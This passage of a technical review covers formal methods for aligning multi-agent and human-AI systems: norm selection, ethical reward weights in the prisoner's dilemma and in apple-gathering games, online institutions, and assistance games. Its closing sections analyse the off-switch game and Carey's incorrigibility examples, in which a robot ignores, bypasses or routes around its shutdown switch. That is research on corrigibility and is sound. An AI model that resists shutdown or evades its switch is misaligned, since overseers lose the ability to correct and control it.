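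A designer may instead have a list of ready-made norms and need to choose which to adopt together. *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) writes this choice as a linear program with a variable for each norm that is 1 if the designer adopts it and 0 if not. The constraints rule out combining norms that are incompatible, interchangeable or already covered by a more general norm, and they keep the total cost within a budget. The objective is to represent as many of the proposed norms as possible at the lowest cost, while supporting the values that the society prefers. The problem is NP-hard even without the values, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, although good solvers exist for programs of this kind.

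Serramia and colleagues give an example of border control at an airport. One norm lets all passengers cross without doing anything further, and another requires all passengers to fill in a form. The designer has declared these two norms incompatible. A third norm requires only local residents to fill in the form, and the example treats it as compatible with free crossing. Locals could then cross without doing anything further, but would also have to fill in a form. The solver accepts this pair because nobody declared a conflict between the two norms. Its answer is correct for the relations it was given, but someone still has to check that the list of relations is complete.

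The solver also needs as input a score for how far each norm promotes each value. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* notes that researchers often use such scores without explaining the mathematics behind them, and names the work of Sierra and colleagues as an exception. Montes and Sierra make a similar criticism, and instead use simulated outcomes to calculate how far a norm promotes a value. Their method relies on a judgement about how people will behave rather than about the norm itself. For a ban on reading other people's messages, judging the norm directly may well be more reliable.

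### Protocols that no other protocol beats

The taxes chosen for equality conflict with those chosen for fairness, so a designer might prefer to see all the reasonable compromises before choosing one. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) proposes evolutionary algorithms that optimise for several values at once in a society of differing agents. These algorithms are still heuristic searches, but there is an exact result for a single agent.

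*Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) studies protocols, the written procedures that organisations give their members. It represents a protocol as a number from 0 to 1 for each action in each state. A 0 forbids the action, a 1 makes it obligatory, and any number in between permits it and gives the probability that someone following the protocol will take it. A protocol is therefore formally the same as a policy.

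Each transition has a score from −1 to 1 for each value. A path's score is the weighted sum of its transitions' scores, with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, multiplied by 1 − γ so that the result stays between −1 and 1. The alignment of a protocol is the average score of the paths that start from a given state, weighted by how likely each path is under the protocol.

A protocol is Pareto-optimal if no other protocol does better on one value without doing worse on another. By the theorem, a protocol is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is a Pareto-optimal policy of a multi-objective Markov decision process, which has a separate reward for each value. This holds if the next state depends only on the present state and action, and γ is less than 1.

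The proof is short. Use the scores for each value as the rewards for that objective. The expected discounted reward of a policy π is then the same sum as in the definition of alignment, except for the factor 1 − γ:

alignment of π with *v* = (1 − γ) × expected discounted reward of π for *v*

The factor is positive and the same for every protocol, so one protocol scores higher than another on a value exactly when it yields more of that reward. The two rankings therefore agree on every value, and the same protocols are Pareto-optimal in both. This lets designers use existing algorithms, such as Pareto multi-objective value iteration, which finds the scores of all the Pareto-optimal policies in a finite number of steps. A second procedure recovers the policy behind any score that the designer picks.

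Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated firefighter, whose two values are professionalism and proximity to the community. A state records the fire's intensity, the number of people inside, whether the equipment is ready, the visibility and the firefighter's health, which makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 400 states. The firefighter can evacuate someone, contain the fire, attack it aggressively, coordinate with other agencies to get the equipment ready, or assess the situation to improve visibility.

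They first score a protocol that they wrote by hand: assess the situation, then put out the fire, then evacuate the four occupants.

| Action | Times | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess and plan | 1 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Contain the fire | 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Evacuate an occupant | 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

With γ = 0.7, the discounted sums are 2.77 and 0.41, and multiplying by 0.3 gives scores of 0.83 for professionalism and 0.12 for proximity. Proximity scores low because the rescues come last, when discounting has reduced their weight. The paper's example is slightly inconsistent, because it starts the fire at "moderate", which is two steps above no fire, but counts three containment steps. With two steps, the scores would be 0.82 and 0.18, which doesn't affect the theorem.

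The algorithm found 50 Pareto-optimal protocols for the same starting state. The one with the highest proximity score (0.74, with 0.48 for professionalism) starts by evacuating somebody. Under the rules of the simulation, this injures the firefighter, because the fire is moderate, the visibility is poor and the equipment isn't ready. Neither score reflects the injury, since the scores fall to −1 only if the firefighter is incapacitated. So a protocol can be provably Pareto-optimal and still injure the person who follows it. The decision-makers who choose among the 50 see only the two scores, unless they are given more information.

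The theorem covers one agent whose surroundings follow fixed probabilities. A team fits this description if its members all follow a single joint protocol, or if all but one of them behave in a fixed way. If the others adapt to what the firefighter does, the probabilities change and the protocol may stop being optimal. (Agents that learn together need methods of their own.)

### What an average leaves out

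The degree of alignment is an average, so one disastrous path may barely change it. Suppose that, of 1,000 equally long paths, 999 have an average preference of 0.1 each and one has −1. The degree of alignment is (99.9 − 1)/1,000, or about 0.099, compared with 0.1 if the last path were like the others.

The variance of the preferences, which Sierra and colleagues suggest might be informative, wouldn't help much here. The standard deviation between these paths is about 0.035, which looks harmless. The average of the worst 1% of paths is more revealing, at −0.01 compared with 0.1 for a system without the disaster. A designer who must rule out the worst path entirely needs a guarantee for every run rather than an average.

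Averaging within a path causes a similar problem. Suppose that β exploits α for five rounds of the untaxed game and α exploits β for the next five. Both end with 45, so the measure in the tax experiment gives 0, the same as for two players who cooperated throughout. But halfway through, α had nothing and β had 45. If α had to pay rent after round five, the gains from the later rounds came too late. The measure Montes and Sierra use for their equilibrium distinguishes the two paths because it scores every state along the way. It gives this path −0.29 and steady cooperation 1. Their tax model scores only the final state, so it has the same problem, but they mention that a designer could use the average or the minimum over all the states visited. The minimum is the safer choice if a bad period does lasting harm.

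The equal weighting of paths is a more serious problem, because it can reverse the ranking of two norms. In the earlier example, a fine of 4 for each defection makes cooperation the better move for a self-interested player. Suppose the value is the players' combined gain in one round. If both players choose by tossing a coin, the average is (12 + 9 + 9 + 6)/4 = 9 without the fine and (12 + 5 + 5 − 2)/4 = 5 with it, so the fine appears to be a bad norm. If both players are self-interested, they earn 6 without the fine and 12 with it. The coin-tossing calculation includes fines that self-interested players would avoid by cooperating.

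Sierra and colleagues propose giving less weight to improbable transitions where the probabilities are known. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do this in their definition by weighting each path by its probability under the protocol. But the operators of an open platform don't write the participants' policies, so they have to estimate these probabilities or derive them from an assumption about what the participants want.

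It helps to calculate how wrong the assumption can be before the choice of norm changes. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the players are self-interested, that the rest toss coins, and that the system pairs them at random. The average combined gain is 9 − 3*r* without the fine and 5 + 7*r* with it. The fine is the better norm if more than 40% of the players are self-interested, so an operator who is confident that the figure is above 70% doesn't need to know it exactly.

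That figure can change after the operator adopts the norm. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, describe a system as in equilibrium when its members' values and its norms align with each other, but say this doesn't last because members come and go and their values evolve. They consider detecting this drift an open research problem. For the fine, the operator could keep a running estimate of *r* from the players' moves and reconsider the norm if the estimate approached 40%.

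## Setting rewards so that a group of learning agents behaves as intended

A designer who trains the agents can change the rewards they learn from, as well as the rules they act under. It would be convenient to do this one agent at a time, proving that each is aligned with its own user before combining them.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why aligning each agent with its own user is not enough. Suppose agent α works for Ana, agent β works for Ben, and each agent has been proved to maximise its own user's gain. Both proofs are correct, yet both agents defect, so Ana and Ben get 3 each instead of the 6 each they would get if both agents cooperated.

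So aligning every part of a system does not guarantee that the whole system is aligned. Nor is it necessary, since two crude programs that always cooperate would earn 6 each even though they take no account of what their users want.

The same gap exists between testing one language model and deploying many copies of it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Mutual defection is an example of conflict. Pricing agents would be colluding if each served its own shop perfectly but together they kept prices high at the customers' expense. Testing one agent with one user would not detect either of these failures.

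Proofs about single agents combine into a proof about the group when each agent has a dominant policy, meaning one that is best for it whatever the others do. A designer can then predict what each agent will do without predicting the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is dominant. Ethical embedding changes the rewards so that the behaviour the designer wants is dominant instead.

### Ethical embedding for one agent

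The single-agent version dates from 2021, when Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, proved that a large enough ethical reward works under one condition. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write the rewards separately. The individual reward is what the agent would pursue anyway. The normative reward is zero or negative and penalises breaking a norm. The evaluative reward is zero or positive and goes to praiseworthy actions.
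2. Find a reference policy. An ethical policy collects the highest possible normative reward and also the highest possible evaluative reward. The reference policy is an ethical policy that earns as much individual reward as any ethical policy can.
3. Find the smallest ethical weight *w* at which every optimal policy is ethical in this sense.
4. Train the agent on its individual reward plus *w* times the sum of the two ethical rewards.

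The theorem applies only if at least one ethical policy exists, a condition philosophers call "ought implies can". This condition fails if, for example, an agent earns evaluative reward for giving to the poor but can give only what it has stolen. No policy can then both minimize thefts and maximize gifts, so none is ethical.

The proof relies on a finite Markov decision process having finitely many deterministic policies. Write V(π) for the individual reward that a policy π collects over time and E(π) for its ethical reward. If π is the reference policy and ρ is an unethical one, E(π) is larger than E(ρ), so π has the higher weighted total whenever

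*w* > (V(ρ) − V(π)) / (E(π) − E(ρ))

Each unethical policy gives one such threshold, and a weight above the largest of them rules out all the unethical policies at once.

Checking every policy would take too long, so the algorithm works with the convex hull, which is the set of policies that are optimal for some choice of weights. Each policy's total is a straight line when plotted against *w*, and the algorithm searches for the value of *w* above which the reference policy's line stays highest. Since Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that the normative and evaluative rewards can share a single weight, the algorithm needs only part of the hull.

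### The weight for the prisoner's dilemma

Let the ethical reward be 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If β always cooperates, α's threshold is (9 − 6)/(1 − 0) = 3. If β always defects, it is also (3 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 3. Cooperating is therefore dominant for any weight above 3. At exactly 3, α does equally well either way and all four outcomes are equilibria, so the designer needs to set the weight somewhat above 3.

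Suppose the designer picks 3.5 but has slightly underestimated what an agent gains by defecting alone. The table gives α's weighted reward for the designer's estimate of that gain, 9, and for its true value, 10.

| | α cooperates | α defects (lone gain 9) | α defects (lone gain 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **β cooperates** | 9.5 | 9 | 10 |
| **β defects** | 3.5 | 3 | 3 |

If the gain is 9, cooperating wins in both rows and the users get 6 each. If it is 10, α does best by doing the opposite of what β does, and the same holds for β. The game then has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria without randomisation, and in each of them one agent exploits the other. One user gets 10 and the other gets nothing. (There is also an equilibrium in which both toss a coin and earn 4.75 each on average.)

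Without any ethical reward, each user would have had 3, so an ethical reward that is slightly too small can produce more inequality than none. Which user loses may depend on chance, because if α happens to defect more than half the time early in training, β learns to cooperate, which makes defecting even better for α.

If the lone gain is 10, any weight above 4 keeps both agents cooperating. In general, a weight of *w* (above 3) does so as long as the lone gain is below 6 + *w*. A designer who is unsure of the payoffs should probably calculate the weight from the largest plausible lone gain rather than the best estimate.

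The method's developers recommend the smallest weight that works, mainly for reasons of training. Too large a weight can make agents neglect their individual objective, and very large rewards can make neural network training unstable. But a minimal weight leaves almost no room for error in the payoffs. In this one-round game, a weight of 10 gives the same equilibrium as 3.5 and preserves it even when the lone gain is almost 16.

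### Several agents learning at once

When β is learning too, α's best policy may keep changing. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the method to Markov games, in which the next state and each agent's reward can depend on every agent's action. In the paper's setup, all agents get the same ethical reward for the same action, and no action earns both an ethical reward and a penalty.

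The main theorem requires a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, whatever the other agents do, each agent's policy earns the most normative reward and the most evaluative reward, and it earns the most individual reward of any ethical policy. If a finite game has such an equilibrium, some weight makes that equilibrium dominant in the weighted game. The prisoner's dilemma qualifies because cooperating is the only action that earns the ethical reward of 1, and it does so whatever the other agent does.

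To compute the weight, the process splits the game into single-agent problems. For each agent, it fixes the other agents' policies arbitrarily and finds that agent's reference policy. It then combines these policies into a reference policy for the whole group. Finally, it calculates the weight each agent needs when the others follow this group policy, and takes the largest.

This calculation needs two further assumptions. First, the reference equilibrium must be strict, meaning that each agent has only one best ethical policy. Second, any weight that makes the reference a Nash equilibrium must also make it dominant, so an agent must need the largest weight to behave ethically when all the others already do. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues have in mind situations where a few helpers are enough, such as a child drowning in a shallow pond with several people nearby.

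A small change to the prisoner's dilemma violates the second assumption. Suppose mutual defection gives each agent 5 instead of 3. With β fixed at cooperation, α's threshold is still 3, so the process might settle on 3.5. But if β defects, α gets 3.5 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria.

Which equilibrium the agents will reach is a problem of equilibrium selection. Here α does better by cooperating only if β cooperates more than 75% of the time, so two learners that start by choosing each action with equal probability will tend to end up in mutual defection. The theorem still holds, since any weight above 5 makes cooperation dominant, but the process does not find this higher threshold because it tests only the case where the others cooperate.

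### Apples and a donation box

The test case is an adapted version of the gathering game, a small simulated world that researchers use to study agents sharing resources. Two agents move around a 3-by-4 grid where apples grow in three places. Each agent needs ten apples to survive. If both step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent gets it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues added a box in which agents can leave apples for each other.

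An agent's individual reward is 1 for each apple it gathers, and −1 for each apple it donates and for each step on which it has too few apples to survive. The ethical reward, which represents beneficence, is 0.7 for donating a surplus apple when the box has room and −1 for trying to take an apple from the box despite having enough.

In a state where both agents have surplus apples and none are growing nearby, donating is worth 0.7*w* − 1 and doing nothing is worth 0, so donating is better only if the weight *w* exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Over the whole game the weight has to be higher, presumably because donating uses up moves. With a box that holds five apples, the efficient agent needed a weight of 1.6 and the other needed 2.6, so both trained with 2.6. The weight was 2.2 for a box that holds one apple and 1.9 for a box that holds 15.

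Each agent learned separately using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. The table shows the final number of apples, averaged over 50 simulations of each version. Agent 2 is the efficient one. The Gini ratio runs from 0 (equal) to 1.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | In the box | Both survive | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No ethical reward** | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 40% | 0.60 |
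| **Box holds 1** | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.28 |
| **Box holds 5** | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 | 100% | 0.18 |
| **Box holds 15** | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 | 100% | 0.08 |

In the ethical versions, the efficient agent gathers enough for itself and then donates. The other agent takes what it needs and, once it is safe, donates too. The effect is large, although 50 successes out of 50 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

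The fall in inequality is less impressive than it looks, because with the largest box, more than a third of the apples end up in storage when neither agent needs them. The agents earn ethical reward for putting apples in the box even when nobody is short of food.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that this game meets the conditions of their theorem, but the argument has gaps. Suppose both agents stand next to the same two apples. The less efficient agent should go for whichever apple the other leaves, so no fixed choice of moves is best against every opponent. "Gather as many apples as possible" is therefore not a single dominant policy, though it sounds like one.

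The ethical rewards also conflict. When the box is full, an agent that has enough apples can take one out and put it back, which breaks the norm but earns another reward for donating. The policy with the most donations therefore isn't the policy with the fewest violations, so the game has no ethical policy if the definition is taken literally.

This causes no problem with the rewards used in the experiment. Taking an apple carries a penalty of 1, and donating it one step later is worth only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 after discounting. But the paper claims that the scale doesn't matter, and that a reward of 2.34 for donating would lead to the same behaviour. At 2.34, the donation would be worth 1.87 after discounting, which is more than the penalty, so the agent would collect more ethical reward by repeatedly emptying and refilling the box. The theorem behind the claim may be correct, but this game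 doesn't satisfy its premises.

### Larger games without the guarantee

Even this small world has more than five million states if the model counts every apple. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues reduced the number to 18,432 by recording only whether an agent has no apples, too few, just enough or a surplus, and by using similar categories for the box. A larger map with more agents needs deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks estimate the values that Q-learning would store in a table. These methods often work well, but there is no general proof that they find an optimal policy or an equilibrium.

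Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024), in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, accept this loss. They train the agents once with a weight of 10 on the ethical reward, to get a reference policy, and once with a weight of 0. For each agent, they then calculate the weight at which the reference policies score as well as those learned without ethical reward. One agent in their larger game scored −164.65 + 15.33*w* under the reference policies and −125.33 − 0.28*w* under the others. These scores are equal when *w* is about 2.5, so they trained the agents again at 2.6, and the agents behaved almost exactly as they had at 10.

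This calculation compares outcomes in which all the agents change policy together, so it doesn't measure the temptation in the prisoner's dilemma, which is to defect alone. There it gives (3 − 6)/(1 − 0) = −3, because both agents already do better under mutual cooperation than under mutual defection. The algorithm would still find a suitable weight if its training step found the equilibria, because it retrains the agents at each candidate weight and raises the weight slightly if they still misbehave. But with steps of 0.1, it would have to train them more than 30 times.

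*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, a later version by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, gets its reference from an algorithm that always puts the ethical reward first. It then searches for the weight by repeatedly halving an interval. With an initial interval of 0 to 10 and a stopping width below 0.2, the search takes six rounds of training. In the prisoner's dilemma it would return 3.125, which works only if the gain from defecting alone is below 9.125.

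The table gives the results of both versions. Agents needed 15 apples to survive in the first two games and 40 in the others.

| Game | Efficient agents | Weight | All survive without ethical reward | All survive with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 agents, 15 apples** | 1 | 2.8 | 0% | 100% |
| **5 agents, 15 apples** | 2 | 2.6 | 0% | 100% |
| **5 agents, 40 apples** | 2 | 2.5 | 10% | 100% |
| **5 agents, 40 apples** | 4 | 1.72 | 66% | 98% |

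The last two games have more than 10⁶⁴ states each, far too many for the exact process. In the first two games, the trained agents took no apples improperly in 1,000 simulations. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) also reports the results for five agents and 15 apples, so the two reports count as one experiment. If the simulations are independent, 1,000 runs without a violation make it unlikely that more than about 0.3% of further runs would contain one. That is good evidence about these trained agents, but it doesn't cover agents retrained from a different starting point.

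The later version also has a weaker target than the exact process, because a weighted game counts as ethical if at least one Nash equilibrium is best-ethical, even if others are not. The prisoner's dilemma with 5 each for mutual defection would pass at a weight of 3.5, although the agents could still end up defecting. Training one set of learners shows which equilibrium that set reaches, but another set might reach a different one.

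The test for whether a weight is high enough adds up all the agents' ethical rewards and accepts a total within 4 of the reference, so one agent's surplus can offset another's shortfall. In the game with four efficient agents, the total was within about 0.2 of the reference, but the one inefficient agent's individual return fell from −7.9 under the reference policy to −18.1 under the policies that the agents finally learned. That agent, which the donations were supposed to help, still survived nearly always. A designer who cares about the weakest participant should check that participant's return separately.

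### Several values in order of priority

Beneficence is the only ethical value in these games. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend the guarantee to several values, but for a single agent, in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*. Their method combines multi-objective reinforcement learning with linear programming. In their example, an autonomous vehicle learns to act on safety, comfort and achievement (its individual objective), and its behaviour depends on the order of the values. They also measure how the computation needed for the guarantee changes as they add values to a synthetic environment.

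The weights can grow quickly as values are added. Suppose that every policy scores a whole number from 0 to 10 on each value, and that one point on a higher value must outweigh any loss on all the lower ones. If the lowest value has a weight of 1, the next needs more than 10, say 11. The third needs more than 10 × 11 + 10 × 1 = 120, say 121, and the fourth needs more than 1,330. A particular environment may need much smaller weights, because policies with such extreme trade-offs may not exist there. If they do, the designer has to combine rewards that differ by a factor of more than a thousand, an imbalance of the kind that Mayoral Macau and colleagues try to avoid when training neural networks.

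### Agents that somebody else trains

An agent could also learn its reference policy directly, with an algorithm that always puts the ethical reward first. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried this in the gathering game, and both agents survived. The researchers still prefer to change the environment's rewards, because a designer can't make outside developers use such an algorithm. If the environment provides only one combined reward, developers can choose any learning method, but they have no separate ethical reward to ignore.

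This protects the designer against unknown algorithms, but not against a developer who ignores the combined reward and trains an agent only on its user's gain. The operator of an open marketplace can influence such an agent only through real consequences. Paying each agent slightly more than 3 for cooperating would cost the operator over 6 per round and raise the players' combined gain, excluding the payments, from 6 to 12. A fine of slightly more than 3 for defecting creates the same incentive and costs the operator nothing, which is a reason to use norms that tax or fine.

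If the operator does neither, agents with ethical rewards are easy to exploit. With a weight of 3.5, α cooperates even with a β that always defects, so Ana gets 0. A selfish agent would have earned her 3.

It doesn't help if most people use ethical agents, either. If a fraction *r* of all agents are ethical and the system pairs them at random, the user of an ethical agent gets 6*r* on average, while the user of a selfish agent gets 9*r* + 3(1 − *r*) = 6*r* + 3. A user therefore gains 3 by switching to a selfish agent, whatever the value of *r*. Although the training has removed the prisoner's dilemma between the agents, their users face the same dilemma when they choose which agent to use.

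In a repeated game, the designer can make the ethical reward depend on the partner's last move. For example, α might earn it only for cooperating with a partner that is new or cooperated in the previous round. If this reward has a weight of 3.5, an α that cares only about the current round will play tit-for-tat, which gives a patient selfish partner a reason to cooperate.

However, cooperation is then no longer dominant in every state, so the agents' history matters. If one of two such agents defects by mistake, they take turns exploiting each other from then on, and each averages 4.5 per round instead of 6. A second mistake can leave both defecting permanently.

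## Guarantees when people are part of the system

Ethical rewards work only on agents that the designer trains. The designer of a marketplace can't retrain its users or inspect how they decide, and can predict only some of what they will do. People's values are also the standard the system has to meet, so a user who keeps breaking a rule may be cheating, or may be showing that the rule doesn't match what people want.

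Designers can control which actions take effect, regardless of the reasons behind them. This requires almost no assumptions about how people think. They can also build machines that are unsure what people want and treat people's reactions as evidence, but this requires quite strong assumptions about how people think.

### Rules that hold whatever people think

Noriega and colleagues call systems like Uber and Amazon online institutions. Each one keeps an institutional state, a finite set of observable facts that is the same for every participant. Participants act by sending messages through the system's interface, and a message changes the state only if it follows the rules. For example, if the highest bid in an auction is 50 and someone bids 40, the site rejects the message and the state doesn't change.

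This lets the designer prove properties by induction. The designer shows that a property holds in the starting state and that no admitted action or recognised event can break it. The property then holds in every state the system can reach, whether the participants are honest, malicious or confused.

In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza consider a system that coordinates human-driven and self-driving vehicles in a city. Among other instruments, they suggest a limited-access zone with automated gates. Suppose that the zone may hold at most 500 vehicles, that it starts empty, and that a gate opens only if the count is below 500. We can then prove, without referring to the drivers, that the count never exceeds 500, because an entry can raise it to 500 at most and an exit lowers it.

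But the proof covers only the computer's count. If a car slips in behind the 500th before the gate closes, there are 501 cars in the zone and the computer still counts 500. Noriega and colleagues require an online institution to be cohesive, meaning that the relevant part of the world, the abstract rules and the software all change together. They also require integrity, which includes interfaces that work correctly and data that nobody can corrupt. If two gates each read a count of 499 and opened at the same moment, the software fault would break the cap even though no driver had misbehaved.

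Cohesiveness is much easier to achieve in an auction than on a street. Noriega and Plaza assume that all activity is online, so every action is a message. A refused bid has no effect, but a driver who ignores a red light still crosses the junction. The system can only record and punish physical violations like this one, so the designer again has to predict whether the punishment will deter people.

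The system also can't make anything happen by refusing actions. Noriega and Plaza suggest that it might have to guarantee "no traffic deadlock ever" and fluid traffic at peak hours. Closing the gates can prevent overcrowding, and never opening them would fully satisfy the cap, but traffic flows only if drivers keep moving, and no gate can stop a car from breaking down.

The guarantee doesn't cover people's motives or what happens outside the system either. The gate treats a nurse on her way to work the same as a man following his former wife. Drivers it turns away may fill the streets just outside the zone, where the system doesn't count them. A ride-hailing service can refuse to record a trip that breaks its rules, but it can't stop the driver and passenger from agreeing on a cash fare.

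Noriega and colleagues claim less than a proof by induction would establish. They take "provably aligned" to mean that alignment can be determined by an objective, informal method that needn't include a formal proof. Noriega and Plaza relax Russell's wording in the same way, and list "provably" aligned systems as a subject for further study. Their approach therefore lets designers prove some properties of a system, but doesn't prove that the whole system serves its users' values.

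### A machine that is unsure what people want

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Russell's proposal that machines should be uncertain about human preferences. It defines a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability distribution over θ. The robot therefore has the fixed aim of serving the human but has to learn what that involves.

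Their example shows how this differs from watching a person and copying her goals. A human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52, a human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this as the human's best work would conclude that θ is above one half and make 90 paperclips, for a total of 47.84. If the human instead makes one of each, worth only 1, the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

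So she should make one of each whenever θ lies between about 0.446 and 0.554, even though this is slightly wasteful in itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to teach rather than just perform the task. Teaching makes the robot's inference harder, because the meaning of an action depends on what the person would have done if she had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence on the person's entire policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

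### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to examine when a robot would let a person turn it off. A robot considering an action has three options. It can bypass the person and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case it is and decides correctly, she allows the action only when it is good for her, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Because the robot's only objective is to benefit her, it gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

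The paper's theorem generalises this. If the person is rational, deferring is never worse for the robot than acting or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because the person's decision is free information, which can't hurt an agent that uses it well.

People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, deferring is worth

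0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot is wrong if it acts on its best guess. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot defers exactly when the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure of a good outcome defers only to a person who errs less than 1% of the time. So the incentive to defer shrinks as the robot learns, and a completely certain robot defers only to a person who never errs.

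Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept some of this as correct. A self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about the action's worth follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of deferring:

Δ = σ² × E[*slope*] − |μ| × Pr(*correction*)

The slope is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow an action as its worth rises. A correction is a decision against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's choices follow her interests. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the switch operated at random instead of being controlled by a person.

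In their version, the person errs mostly when little is at stake. She allows an action of worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. If β is 2, she chooses wrongly about 38% of the time when the stake is 1, but only 0.7% of the time when it is 10. This assumption is favourable, because some of the most serious decisions are also unfamiliar and urgent, and people may do worse at those than a constant error rate implies.

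The designer can't solve the problem just by making the robot less certain. The paper finds that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that adding artificial doubt reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. The analysis is also limited to robots whose only source of information is the switch. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them, and then decide.

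*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) points out that standard assistance games leave out what the AI knows about the world that the human doesn't. For example, a warehouse robot may have inspected a shelf and found it sound, while its supervisor sees only a heavy load and moves to switch the robot off. Her overall error rate might be 5%, but in this situation the robot can be nearly certain that she is wrong, so deferring is worth 0 and acting is worth 10. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown.

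*The Oversight Game* also reports that a method called AssistanceZero gave effective help in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The approach can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a large environment, but this result doesn't establish that the robot's model of its user is right, which the argument about deference requires.

### When the machine's model is wrong

A robot uses its own estimate of *e* to decide whether to defer. Suppose the person errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 5. If the robot estimates that she errs half the time, it values deferring at 6 − 5 = 1, which is less than the 2 it expects from acting without her, so it acts. On average, this yields 3 less than deferring would have, and in 40% of cases the robot does something harmful that she would probably have stopped.

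Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a worse case, in which the programmers can make a sign error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. The person knows which value the risky action has. In 10% of cases the robot's code contains the error, so the robot values the outcome of −50 at +54 and takes the risky action whatever she tells it. In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, the outcome is −50. Even if she gives ideal instructions, the average value is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

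Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats an order to shut down as a mistake. It is uncertain about θ but takes its own formula as given, so the person's orders can't correct an error in the formula. If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. She then gets 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

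This works only if the robot can't get around the switch. In another of Carey's games, the faulty robot takes a route on which the switch isn't available. A large reward for shutting down makes a robot without faults shut down as well, and a reward that leaves the robot indifferent between shutting down and continuing works only until it finds some tiny benefit in avoiding the switch.

Smitha Milli and colleagues had already proposed a remedy for wrong models. The machine follows orders for a trial period and checks whether its model predicts them. If the model predicts badly, the machine keeps following orders from then on. Carey replies that the check can fail for the same reason as the model. Suppose a robot can't tell two actions apart, registers both as "a", and always performs the worse one. It will see the person choose "a" every time, conclude that its model predicts her perfectly,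 and then do the wrong thing indefinitely.

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether a machine's occasional disobedience is a feature, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a bug, as Carey holds. Both positions follow from the same arithmetic. If the person really errs half the time, deferring is worth 1 and acting is worth 2, so an obedient robot serves her less well. But this argument holds only if the robot's model is right, and people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the model is wrong.

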